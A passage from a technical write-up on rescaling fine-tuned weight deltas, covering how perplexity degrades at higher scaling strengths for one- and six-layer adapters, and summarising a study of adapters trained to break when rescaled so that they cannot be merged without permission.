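With six layers, perplexity falls to 1.71 at the trained point and rises to 219 at three times that strength, about forty times worse than before training. With one layer, it only rises back to about its value before training. Ekin and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but they suspect that the effect accumulates across the modules.

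The rise in perplexity looks more sudden than it is because perplexity is the exponential of the error that training minimises. For six layers, this error exceeds its value at the trained point by 0.38 at a multiplier of 1.5, 1.45 at 2 and 4.85 at 3. A parabola fitted at 2 would give 0.36, 1.45 and 5.8. So the error grows steadily, with no sign of a threshold at which the network suddenly fails. For one layer, the increases are 0.08, 0.33 and 1.03, so the error rose nearly five times as much with six layers.

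The comparison doesn't isolate accumulation, though it is a natural explanation, because the six-layer version also has six times as many trained parameters and may push harder in total at every setting. A fairer test would give one layer a push as large as the six combined. Each module also normalises its input, so growth in the hidden state's length can't pass directly from one module to the next, and any accumulation has to come from changes in the hidden state's direction.

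Even with those reservations, the result is relevant to personality deltas, which usually change every layer. It also shows that an adapter that works well at α = 1 may not work well at higher values. The six-layer version was the better of the two at α = 1 but the worse by α = 1.5, so someone choosing between two adapters for extrapolation could easily pick the wrong one by comparing them only at α = 1.

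### Adapters trained to fail when rescaled

Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes a weight change only at a coefficient of 1 and doesn't ensure that it works at any other. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* to protect published adapters from being merged without permission. Merging methods usually rescale each adapter, so one that works only at its trained strength will degrade the merged model.

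At each training step, their method measures the error with the weight change at full strength and again at a randomly drawn strength s that is not close to 1. It then lowers

error at 1 − λ × (1/s) × error at s

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The minus sign means that training makes the model worse at s on purpose. The factor 1/s strengthens the signal from small values of s, where the weight change has less influence on the error.

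Jang and colleagues tested this mainly on CLIP image classifiers with eight datasets. At full strength, the protected adapters for the smallest model averaged 88.1% accuracy, the same as ordinary ones. At half strength, the protected adapters' accuracy collapsed on every dataset, while the ordinary adapters stayed fairly stable. They also merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones by simple addition, using the best merging coefficient they found. Average accuracy was 23%, compared with 48% when all eight adapters were ordinary and 42% for the original model with no adapter.

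There is less evidence for language models. On two sets of mathematics problems, protected adapters for Llama-3.1-8B performed about as well as ordinary ones when used alone, but their performance collapsed when they were blended with another adapter over a wide range of proportions. Blending adds a second adapter as well as changing the scale of the first, so this result doesn't test scaling alone.

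A personality delta could break the model at α = 0.5 even if the models at α = 0 and α = 1 both work, so interpolation carries a risk as well as extrapolation. Jang and colleagues' adapters work at both ends of the range but fail in between. In terms of the log-odds formula, their training creates so much curvature that the straight part near α = 0 is of no practical use. The smooth curves in the personality experiments therefore depend on the weight changes that ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce, and a different training method could produce a different curve with the same trait score at α = 1.

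A developer could presumably also reverse the method by drawing α at random during training and rewarding the model for coherent text at each value, instead of penalizing success at other strengths. The target could perhaps be a milder or stronger version of the trait, depending on α. This might widen the usable range of α or make the trait's expression rise more linearly with it. It would need training examples at several levels of the trait, which neither the Big Five dialogues nor the Myers-Briggs data provide.
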